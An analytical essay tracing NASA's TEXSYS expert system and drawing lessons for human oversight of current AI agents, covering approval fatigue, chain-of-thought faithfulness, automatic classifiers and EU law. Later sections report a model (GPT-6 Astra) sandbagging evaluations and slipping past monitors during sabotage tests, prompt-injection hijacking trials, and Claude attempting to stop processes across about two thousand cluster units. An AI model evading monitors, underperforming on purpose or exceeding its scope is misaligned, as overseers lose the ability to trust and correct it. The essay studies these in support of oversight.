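Culbert and his colleagues proposed that a panel of users, developers, managers and independent specialists review each rule in an expert system. NASA already used this kind of panel to approve flight rules, the written instructions for handling problems during a mission. Culbert's team thought an expert system's rules might even be easier to check than conventional code because they could look much like those instructions.

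This is persuasive for individual rules, but rules also interact. TEXSYS's 340 rules form 57,630 possible pairs, and a diagnosis may depend on a chain of more than two rules. Culbert and his colleagues acknowledged that most rule-based programs were hard to divide into independent parts, so engineers had to retest the whole program before each release.

In the same proceedings, St. Clair, Bond and Flachsbart of McDonnell Douglas suggested a way to organize this work. For each test case, let *E* be the set of conclusions the expert system reaches and *C* the set of correct conclusions. The differences between the sets show two kinds of error:

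- *E* − *C* contains the false conclusions, such as TEXSYS's false leak alarms. The engineer traces the chain of rules back to the faulty one and may add a condition so that it applies less often.
- *C* − *E* contains the missed conclusions, such as a blockage that TEXSYS failed to diagnose. The engineer may relax a condition that is too strict or write a new rule.

A rule can belong to several chains, so a repair that fixes one diagnosis may break another. The engineer therefore has to rerun all the test cases after each round of repairs. The program also counts how often each rule fires and how often it contributes to a correct conclusion, which helps identify suspect rules. But the method can miss errors in reasoning, because two faulty rules may happen to produce the right answer.

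Glass and Hill and Faltisco say NASA kept TEXSYS off the station because of its software, hardware and memory requirements. They do not cite verification as a reason. Verification was still a serious problem for any program that would control equipment, though it mattered less for one that only advised people. TEXSYS had been tested on only ten of the known component faults.

### Two centers and a late choice of equipment

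The project involved four divisions at two NASA centers, and Glass says the "cultural differences" between the centers were an obstacle. Researchers like those at Ames have good reason to build general, reusable tools, while thermal engineers like those at Johnson want a program that works on their particular loop.

The late choice of equipment made this difference a bigger problem. Dominick and colleagues listed identifying the user early as their first lesson, because the team had built features into its tools before it knew which cooling system the tools would serve. But the flexible model, which was partly a response to the same uncertainty, later proved useful.

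Ames delivered its software to Johnson in February 1989 and posted technical staff there in rotation until the August demonstration. The programmers could watch the loop, correct a rule and try it again while the thermal engineers looked on. The engineers came to trust TEXSYS during this period, although it is impossible to tell how much of that trust came from working together and how much from improvements to the program.

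The arrangement lasted only as long as the project. McDonnell Douglas made its own thermal systems group responsible for the successor, so that the people designing the hardware could keep the model up to date. Hill and Faltisco considered this a clear advantage. They were defending their own company's decision, but the history of TEXSYS supports them.

NASA's joint demonstration of cooling and electrical power also did not go ahead as planned. NASA funded early work through fiscal year 1988, and the power expert system at Lewis Research Center in Ohio then became a separate project.

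### What the builders left out

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe observed artificial intelligence laboratories for several years, beginning in 1986. In *Engineering Knowledge* (1993), she reported that the people who built expert systems tended to think of knowledge as something a specialist held consciously and could state as rules. They spoke of extracting it in interviews and seldom watched the specialist at work, so they could miss habits the specialist never thought to mention and knowledge spread among several people.

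The sociologist Harry Collins reached a related conclusion while helping to build an expert system for growing semiconductor crystals. In *Artificial Experts* (1990), he argued that such a program seems skilled partly because its users supply the knowledge it lacks. For example, only someone who knows how a material should look can follow an instruction to heat it until it looks right.

These criticisms only partly fit TEXSYS. Its builders had the Johnson engineers' documents and their own loop to experiment on, so they did not rely on interviews with a single specialist.

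The documents described how to run the cooling loop, but not how to run it with TEXSYS attached. During the tests, somebody had to correct the program's records, notice when a task had stalled and decide when to take the program off line. Nobody had done this skilled work before, so no specialist could have described it in advance. Forsythe and Collins help explain why a demonstration could succeed with the developers in the room yet leave a system that was hard to hand over, but they do not show that any particular system ended for this reason.

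### Expert systems in Shuttle mission control

The Real-Time Data System began with its future users in NASA's Mission Operations Directorate, which wanted to support more Shuttle flights without hiring many more flight controllers. According to *Real-time data acquisition at mission control* (Muratore et al., 1990), about half of NASA's staff were Apollo veterans within five years of retirement, and most of the others were under 35 and had worked only on the Shuttle. The directorate also hoped to record what the veterans knew before they left.

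Mission control's existing mainframe mostly displayed numbers, which flight controllers had to interpret. The new system used ordinary Unix workstations to draw diagrams and run both conventional checks and expert systems. Muratore reports in *Space Shuttle telemetry monitoring by expert systems in mission control* that the first two expert systems monitored the Shuttle's communications and main engines. Controllers first used them on STS-26, the 1988 flight that returned the Shuttle to service after the Challenger accident.

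The builders separated data collection, which had to keep up with the telemetry, from reasoning, which could occasionally run late. The communications expert system had about 500 rules in CLIPS, but only about 100 checked for signs of trouble, and a workstation could run those two or three times a second. The other rules ran only after the program had found a problem, when a short delay was acceptable.

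The system also kept all the readings from each one-second transmission together. Suppose a rule reports that a thruster has failed if the computer has commanded it to fire but its chamber pressure is low. If the program combined a new command with the previous second's pressure reading, a healthy thruster would appear to have failed. TEXSYS had a similar problem when its facts went out of date.

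The builders say that the system detected several problems during flights before controllers noticed them on the older displays. However, its data arrived three or four seconds earlier than the mainframe's, so the rules may not fully explain the earlier detection. Some controllers gave up the mainframe displays entirely and relied on the workstations, which is better evidence of acceptance.

This project avoided much of what had hindered TEXSYS. It did not need special computers or have to fit on a spacecraft, and the organization that built it also used it. The controllers still made the decisions. The project had all these advantages at once, so this case cannot show which mattered most.

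Mission control also used commercial tools. Tech Monitor relayed an announcement by Gensym, which sold G2, that three G2 applications would support a flight of the Shuttle Columbia and analyze more than 300 readings a second. This was a vendor's claim made before the flight, but it shows that NASA could by then buy the kind of software that the TEXSYS team had largely had to write.

Engineers kept using rules after the name "expert system" had become less fashionable. *NESTA* describes a program that engineers at NASA's Kennedy Space Center deployed in the 2000s to monitor telemetry while they prepared Shuttles for launch. The program, which NASA called an agent, used a rule engine from Sandia National Laboratories and alerted engineers when the data met conditions they had defined.

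### Remote Agent

In May 1999 NASA let a program called Remote Agent control Deep Space 1, an experimental spacecraft far from Earth. Remote Agent had three main parts. A planner worked out a schedule from the mission's goals, an executive carried it out, and a diagnostic program called Livingstone compared the spacecraft's readings with a model of its components.

Livingstone continued the research that TEXSYS had drawn on. Brian Williams, one of Livingstone's designers, had worked with Johan de Kleer on the diagnostic method that the TEXSYS team adapted. Remote Agent also ran in Lisp, which shows that a Lisp program could fly on a spacecraft with a suitable processor and enough memory.

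The first test began on May 17. The next day Remote Agent stopped making progress because two of its processes were waiting for each other, and the ground team ended the run. The fault depended on the exact order of events and had not appeared in preflight testing. The team found the cause within hours, and a second, shorter test on May 21 completed the remaining objectives. During the experiment Remote Agent correctly handled several simulated failures, including a camera switch that seemed to be stuck on.

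In 1997 Klaus Havelund and his colleagues had checked part of the executive with a model checker, a program that explores every possible order of events in a simplified version of the software. They found five errors. The fault that later appeared in space was of the same kind as one of these, but in a part they had not checked. Mathematical methods could therefore find mistakes that ordinary testing missed, but only in the parts of the software where engineers used them.

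Remote Agent controlled the spacecraft for only a few days, which demonstrated the method but did not show that it was ready for routine use. NASA later rewrote Livingstone in C++ but kept its method, as had happened with CLEAR, and tested the new version on the Earth Observing-1 satellite in 2004.

### Three layers for life support

At Johnson, a different team put a similar division of labor to longer use. Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and colleagues, in *Intelligent Control of Life Support for Space Missions*, describe software with three layers that ran at the same time:

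1. A planner chose the tasks needed to reach a goal, such as storing enough oxygen to burn the crew's waste.
2. A sequencer broke each task into steps that suited the current conditions.
3. A skill manager sent commands to the equipment and watched for their effects.

Each layer sent its results to the one above, which could then change its plan. TEXSYS had similarly separated fast control from slow reasoning, but here the separation was part of the design from the start.

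In 1997 four people lived in a sealed chamber for 91 days while the software moved oxygen and carbon dioxide between them and a chamber of growing wheat. In earlier tests, staff had worked the controls for two eight-hour shifts a day, or 112 hours a week. The software usually needed six to eight hours of attention a week, plus six hours each time the crew's waste was burned and three for each planting and harvest. With waste burned every four days, the total comes to roughly 20 hours a week. The earlier tests did not use identical equipment, so the software may not account for the whole saving.

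A later version controlled a water recovery system from the spring of 2001 to the spring of 2002. It ran 98.75 percent of the time and was down for about four or five days in the year, whereas TEXSYS had to be paused every few hours. An engineer checked the water system from an office three or four times a day and went to the laboratory when something needed attention.

People still had to calibrate sensors, repair computers and deal with unexpected problems, such as clumps of microbes that blocked the water processor. The software let them suspend a single procedure or the automatic control of a whole subsystem. It kept monitoring while they worked by hand, so it had a record of what had changed when it resumed control. TEXSYS had often lost track of the loop's state during manual work.

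Schreckenghost and colleagues wanted engineers to supervise from their offices from the beginning, but thought this was too big a change for people to accept quickly. In 1997 the test rules allowed monitoring and control only from the control room. The team first showed that the software could handle routine work, then added remote monitoring in the water tests. The engineers liked it so much that they asked for more remote features than the team had money to build.

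## Which lessons hold for the oversight of today's automated systems?

The life support engineers at Johnson eventually supervised their software from an office and stepped in when something needed attention. Software developers now supervise AI agents in a similar way. An AI agent combines a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write its own, with tools for actions such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through the company's public interface. Most of the recent evidence therefore comes from programmers. Work on language models in control rooms still consists mainly of designs and prototypes.

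### Approving an agent's actions

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file, much as TEXSYS did before it vented gas. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users approved 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are for safe, routine commands that a careful person would also approve, so that figure alone doesn't prove that users are inattentive. Testing whether they are paying attention requires seeing how they respond to a request they should refuse.

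Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This study resembles the unannounced test that could have shown whether the TEXSYS engineers had become complacent.

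The testers were not risking their own code, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. Those who reached 50 requests may have approved quickly from the start, so fatigue may explain only part of the decline. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was about to make an automatic check the default. Even so, a refusal rate this low is strong evidence against relying on repeated approvals as the main safeguard.

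People did better in a smaller experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond the assigned task. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of these. The rate rises to about 68 percent if we exclude a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of 34 people allowed and many travelers might welcome.

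Yan's participants made only 18 decisions, and each request described the action in plain language. Anthropic's testers saw technical commands, often after they had already seen dozens of others. These differences may explain why Yan's participants caught more, but neither experiment varied them separately.

Yan also tested an arrangement like TEXSYS's permissions for each task. Before the day began, one group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions. When the requests came, they approved 133 of the 199 that went beyond the task. This group blocked about 40 percent of such actions, a smaller share than the people who had set no rules. Yan added participants to this group after random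 assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison, but the rules did not provide extra protection.

The wording of an approval request also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and found that the user's review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the request did not tell them enough. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could do almost anything. Such reports cannot show how often approval fails, because people don't file them when it works.

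People who carefully check one part of an automated system's work do not necessarily check the rest as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports how 203 developers described their own habits. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67 percent of the other developers, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands and some other risky actions without a close look. That may be because a diff gives them something concrete to check, or because careful people are more likely to read diffs.

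Users can supervise an agent without approving each action. Anthropic's February study found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, and the TEXSYS engineers made a similar change over the summer of 1989. However, an interruption shows only that the user was watching at that moment, and users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction. The study does not show whether experienced users would notice a dangerous command.

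Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude Code proposed, compared with 3 percent of its requests for permission to take a single step. Many of those rejections probably concerned the quality of the work rather than safety, but they show that people read some of what they are asked to approve.

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 about these decisions. They recommend that a permission system distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting the whole approach. TEXSYS lacked this distinction, since an operator could veto a request to vent gas but not the diagnosis behind it.

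The TEXSYS team eventually requested confirmation only for venting gas and stopping the pump, and that practice is still a good one. The eight-minute delay in the pump-failure trial is a reason to choose even those few confirmations carefully.

### Written reasoning is not a rule trace

A rule trace from TEXSYS could be a poor explanation, but it accurately recorded part of the computation. If the trace listed the rule for a blocked evaporator, that rule had run. Without that rule, TEXSYS would not have produced the diagnosis unless another rule led to it.

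Many language models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text affects the answer because the model uses it as input when generating the words that follow. But the model calculates each word with a very large network of numbers, and the text may leave out some of what influenced the answer. It may also include steps that seem decisive but made no difference.

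Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step mattered. Let *V* be the probability that the model reaches its eventual answer from the text so far, and *Q* the probability after it has written one more step. The importance of that step is

*A* = *Q* − *V*.

To estimate the probabilities, the researchers restarted the model 50 times from each point and counted how often it reached the same answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error and should check. The two steps looked equally important in the text, but the first check changed nothing. The second found a sign error in a point's position and raised the probability from about 52 to 94 percent, so *A* was 0.42.

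Du and colleagues then asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text. Capable models did better than a simple baseline, but fell well short of what the measurements would have allowed. Training a model for this task helped considerably when the final answer was wrong, but much less when it was right. The experiments used small models, mainly mathematics problems, and programs as judges. The results may therefore not apply to an operator reading a larger model's account of a fault, but they do show that readable reasoning can leave out the information a supervisor most needs.

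Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed high school graduates answers to hard science and mathematics problems that most of them could not solve. Half the answers were wrong. Each group of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation. The table gives the share of right answers that people accepted and the share of wrong answers that they accepted, which follows from the reported accuracy.

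| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, seeing the full reasoning made people more willing to accept right answers but hardly changed how many wrong ones they accepted. These totals don't fully support the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right. People shown arguments for and against an answer accepted the fewest wrong ones, but only about six in a hundred fewer than people shown no explanation, a difference that chance could easily produce. The safest conclusion is that the written reasoning did little to help people catch errors,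 since they accepted more than half of the wrong answers with or without it.

A model's written explanation works as a safeguard only to the extent that people find its mistakes. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who noticed an error in a chain of reasoning trusted the model much less, while those who missed it trusted the model about as much as people who had read sound reasoning.

Companies also use software to check models' reasoning for signs of misbehavior. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra reports that such monitoring has become harder. Compared with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's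 internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

Those were mostly adversarial tests, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. It also says that Astra is better aligned than Sol, meaning that it more reliably does what its users and developers intend. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. But if the software that raised the flags relied partly on written reasoning, some of the improvement could come from Astra revealing less. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to check a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

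Future designs could reveal even less of a model's reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly so that a model can do more of its work before it writes anything. Several safety experts told the magazine that they were less worried about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until a model's reasoning was completely opaque. Their concern is a forecast, and the fact that Astra is harder to monitor does not show that looping is the cause.

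HITEX's independent display of sensor readings partly addressed this problem. The equivalent for a coding agent is a record, collected by separate software, of the files it changed and the commands it ran. Only 20 percent of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

### What happens to skill and attention

Bainbridge expected automation to replace an operator's routine work with tiring supervision. Developers' own reports are consistent with this. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83 percent of developers said that agents reduced their workload, but 63 percent rated at least half of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half of all respondents reported both. The activity they most often found demanding was understanding and reviewing code they had not written.

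The reported savings call for some caution. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them faster, although they took 19 percent longer with the tools. The experiment used tools from early 2025, so newer ones may not slow programmers down, but people can still misjudge how much they help.

It may also have become impractical to supervise agents by reading everything they write. Sixty-nine percent of Wu and colleagues' respondents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, found that some treat passing tests as a guarantee that code is correct. A test covers only what its writer thought to check. TEXSYS had the same weakness when its programmers tuned a rule until it recognized one artificial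 blockage. If an agent writes both the code and the tests, one misunderstanding of the task can also produce faulty code and tests that the code passes.

Medicine now provides more direct evidence than Bainbridge had that people lose skills they stop using. In 2025 Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published a study of four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They looked only at examinations done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of these examinations before the clinics introduced the AI and in 22.4 percent afterwards.

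The drop of six percentage points is consistent with the doctors having come to depend on the AI to direct their attention. But the examinations were not randomly assigned, and changes in workload or patient mix could explain some of the drop. The study also covered only a few months, so it does not show whether the decline continued or whether practice would have reversed it.

Newcomers may never acquire the skill at all. Salerno and colleagues cite work by Balepur and colleagues in which students using coding agents did better on their tasks at first but understood the code less well. NASA's thermal engineers had run the cooling loop for months before they supervised TEXSYS. A programmer who has always worked through an agent would have less experience to draw on when the agent fails.

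### Language models beside plant controllers

Engineers who want to use language models in process plants have mostly returned to the layered arrangement of the 1980s. In Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, the model plans how to recover from a fault, while conventional controllers continue to run the equipment. The model does not have the authority to carry out its own plan. A recovery would proceed like this:

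1. Separate software detects the fault and describes it.
2. The system looks up relevant facts in a database of the plant's components, connections and limits.
3. The language model proposes an action in a fixed format.
4. A validator, a separate program, checks the proposal.
5. If the proposal passes, the controller receives the change. If it fails, the model gets the reason and tries again.
6. After a set number of failures, the plant goes to a safe state that engineers prepared in advance.

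The validator can be symbolic or use a simulation. A symbolic validator checks whether the named valve exists and whether the plant's rules allow the proposed change. This is quick but doesn't account for the plant's physics. For example, a new temperature setpoint may be within its permitted range even though the cooling, already at its maximum, can't reach it. A simulation catches this kind of mistake by trying the action on a numerical copy of the plant, but it takes longer.

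In this design, software does the approving that TEXSYS left to the operator. A validator does not get tired, but its checks are only as reliable as its description of the plant. An outdated entry could mislead it, as one valve's outdated status misled TEXSYS. The simulation method would have been impossible for the Johnson loop, because nobody had a workable simulation of it.

Some of the old burdens remain as well. Vyas and colleagues expect the database of plant knowledge to be the largest cost of deploying such a system, and people must still review the safety-critical parts. They advise against a language model when a set of rules already covers the problem, when the faults are few and well understood, or when the plant must react within milliseconds. They explain how to divide the work but report no figures on how well a language model performs its part.

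Proposals for nuclear plants are more restrictive. *NuHF Claw* (2026) argues that giving an agent unlimited power to act would violate defense in depth, the nuclear industry's practice of using several independent layers of protection. Its agent only makes recommendations, which must pass strict safety gates and account for the operator's estimated mental state. Adjusting advice to the operator is new compared with TEXSYS, but it adds another estimate that could be wrong.

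*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes a smaller role for the language model. An operator of this experimental heating and cooling equipment can ask a question in ordinary language, and OpenAI's GPT-4o selects an analysis and calls conventional software to run it. For instance, the software calculates total power by multiplying voltage by current. The operator can repeat that calculation, so a wrong answer is easier to catch than a wrong diagnosis the model reached by itself.

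These papers support the old lesson that a slow reasoning program should not replace fast control and fixed protection, but they support it more by engineering argument than by results. None of them measures whether operators catch the model's mistakes.

### What European law asks of the overseer

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or as safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. Article 14 of the Act requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate in the circumstances, the people in charge must be able to:

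- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system in a safe state.

The organization that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits, two people must normally each confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

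The TEXSYS team, whose operators could overrule the program or stop the pump themselves, would have recognized much of this list. Several of the requirements also resemble what researchers on operator interfaces had called observability and directability.

The weak point of Article 14 is the duty to remain aware of automation bias, because awareness may not change what people do. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70 percent of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. This evidence is indirect, because the survey measured knowledge of incidents rather than training about bias. Article 14 also sets no minimum rate for catching errors, so a company could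 train its staff, add a stop button and satisfy much of the wording without finding out whether anyone notices a wrong answer.

Makers and users of these systems also have more time to prepare than the original law gave them. The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment has moved them to December 2, 2027, for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as machinery. An ordinary coding agent is not high-risk just because it can run commands.

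### Where the comparison fails

A current agent differs from TEXSYS in ways that make it harder to supervise, even when the screens and the approval buttons look alike.

| | TEXSYS | A current AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it contains | 340 rules and a model of components, all written by people | A network of numbers set by training |
| What it covers | One cooling loop | Many kinds of task |
| How it changes | A programmer edits it | The provider replaces the model, sometimes without notice |
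| Speed | Usually slower than its operators needed | Often faster than a person can check |
| Copies at work | One | As many as the user can pay for |

Engineers could read TEXSYS's rules one by one before it ran. This did not reveal every fault, but when they found a wrong rule, they could change it and know exactly what they had changed. A language model's knowledge of valves is not stored in a single line that an engineer could correct. Its developers can retrain it or add instructions, but they then have to test it broadly to find out what else has changed.

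TEXSYS's narrow scope also made it possible to list the known component faults, but no such list exists for a general agent. A general agent also reads documents and web pages as it works, and somebody can hide instructions in them to hijack it. TEXSYS faced no comparable risk from a pressure sensor, which could give a false reading but not a command to open a valve.

Changes in the model can make old test results unreliable. Vyas and colleagues recommend that plants record which model version made each decision and replay a set of recorded faults after every update. NASA did something similar when it fed readings from 1988 into TEXSYS, but its own staff decided when the program changed. A plant that rents a model from a cloud provider has less control over when the model changes.

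The speed of today's systems changes oversight more for developers than for plant operators. The Johnson staff often had to wait for TEXSYS, whereas a coding agent can produce hundreds of requests in a session and make the developer the bottleneck. Process plants are closer to the TEXSYS case, because a cloud-based language model may take seconds or tens of seconds to respond, which is still slow compared with a conventional controller.

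In the 1989 tests at Johnson, several people supervised one program, whereas today one person may supervise several agents at once. A single agent can also affect a great deal of equipment. In one case Anthropic describes, Claude tried to stop processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster before an automatic check flagged the command. An approval procedure that was only annoying with one slow program can become unworkable under these conditions.

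### Could better models replace human checks?

Anthropic's experiment is a good argument for fewer human approvals. An automatic classifier, which sorts commands into safe and risky, blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers refused only six that it allowed. Adding the testers' decisions to the classifier's would have reduced the number of missed commands only from 116 to 110, and somebody would have had to answer every routine request.

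Data from real use also favored the classifier. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety software had already flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own settings, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing different work. Anthropic also does not report how many safe commands the classifier blocked in the experiment, and people would look for ways around a check that blocks too much.

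If models continue to improve, they should propose fewer dangerous commands. OpenAI's results for Astra are some evidence of this. A person who approves everything adds delay and a false sense of security, and keeping that person only because the procedure requires a human would be hard to defend.

But even a low failure rate matters when many agents run at once, because the number of dangerous commands that get through grows with the number of commands run. Suppose that one command in 100,000 is dangerous, a rate invented for this example, and that the classifier misses 11 percent of those. A developer whose agent runs 200 commands a day would see a dangerous one about every 500 days, and the classifier would probably stop it. A company with 1,000 agents that each run 1,000 commands a day would see ten dangerous commands a day, and the classifier would miss about one of them.

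Rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. In an outside evaluation, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude Code with hidden instructions succeeded against the latest models with the classifier on. When *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. For 720 trials, that is 0.4 percent. But the evaluators ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and if the repetitions added no new information, the limit would be 3/72, or about 4 percent. Attackers also adapt, and in a separate test with artificial attacks designed to find the classifier's weaknesses, it still missed 7 percent of the attacks after Anthropic had strengthened it.

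A classifier that checks an agent may share a weakness with it if the same company trained both on similar material. A plant simulation or a relay that stops a pump fails for different reasons, so such checks are worth keeping even when the agent becomes very good.

The evidence supports removing people from routine approvals that they do badly, provided something better takes over. It gives less support for removing them from decisions that are rare, important and possible to judge from independent evidence. Anthropic similarly advises that people should still review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.
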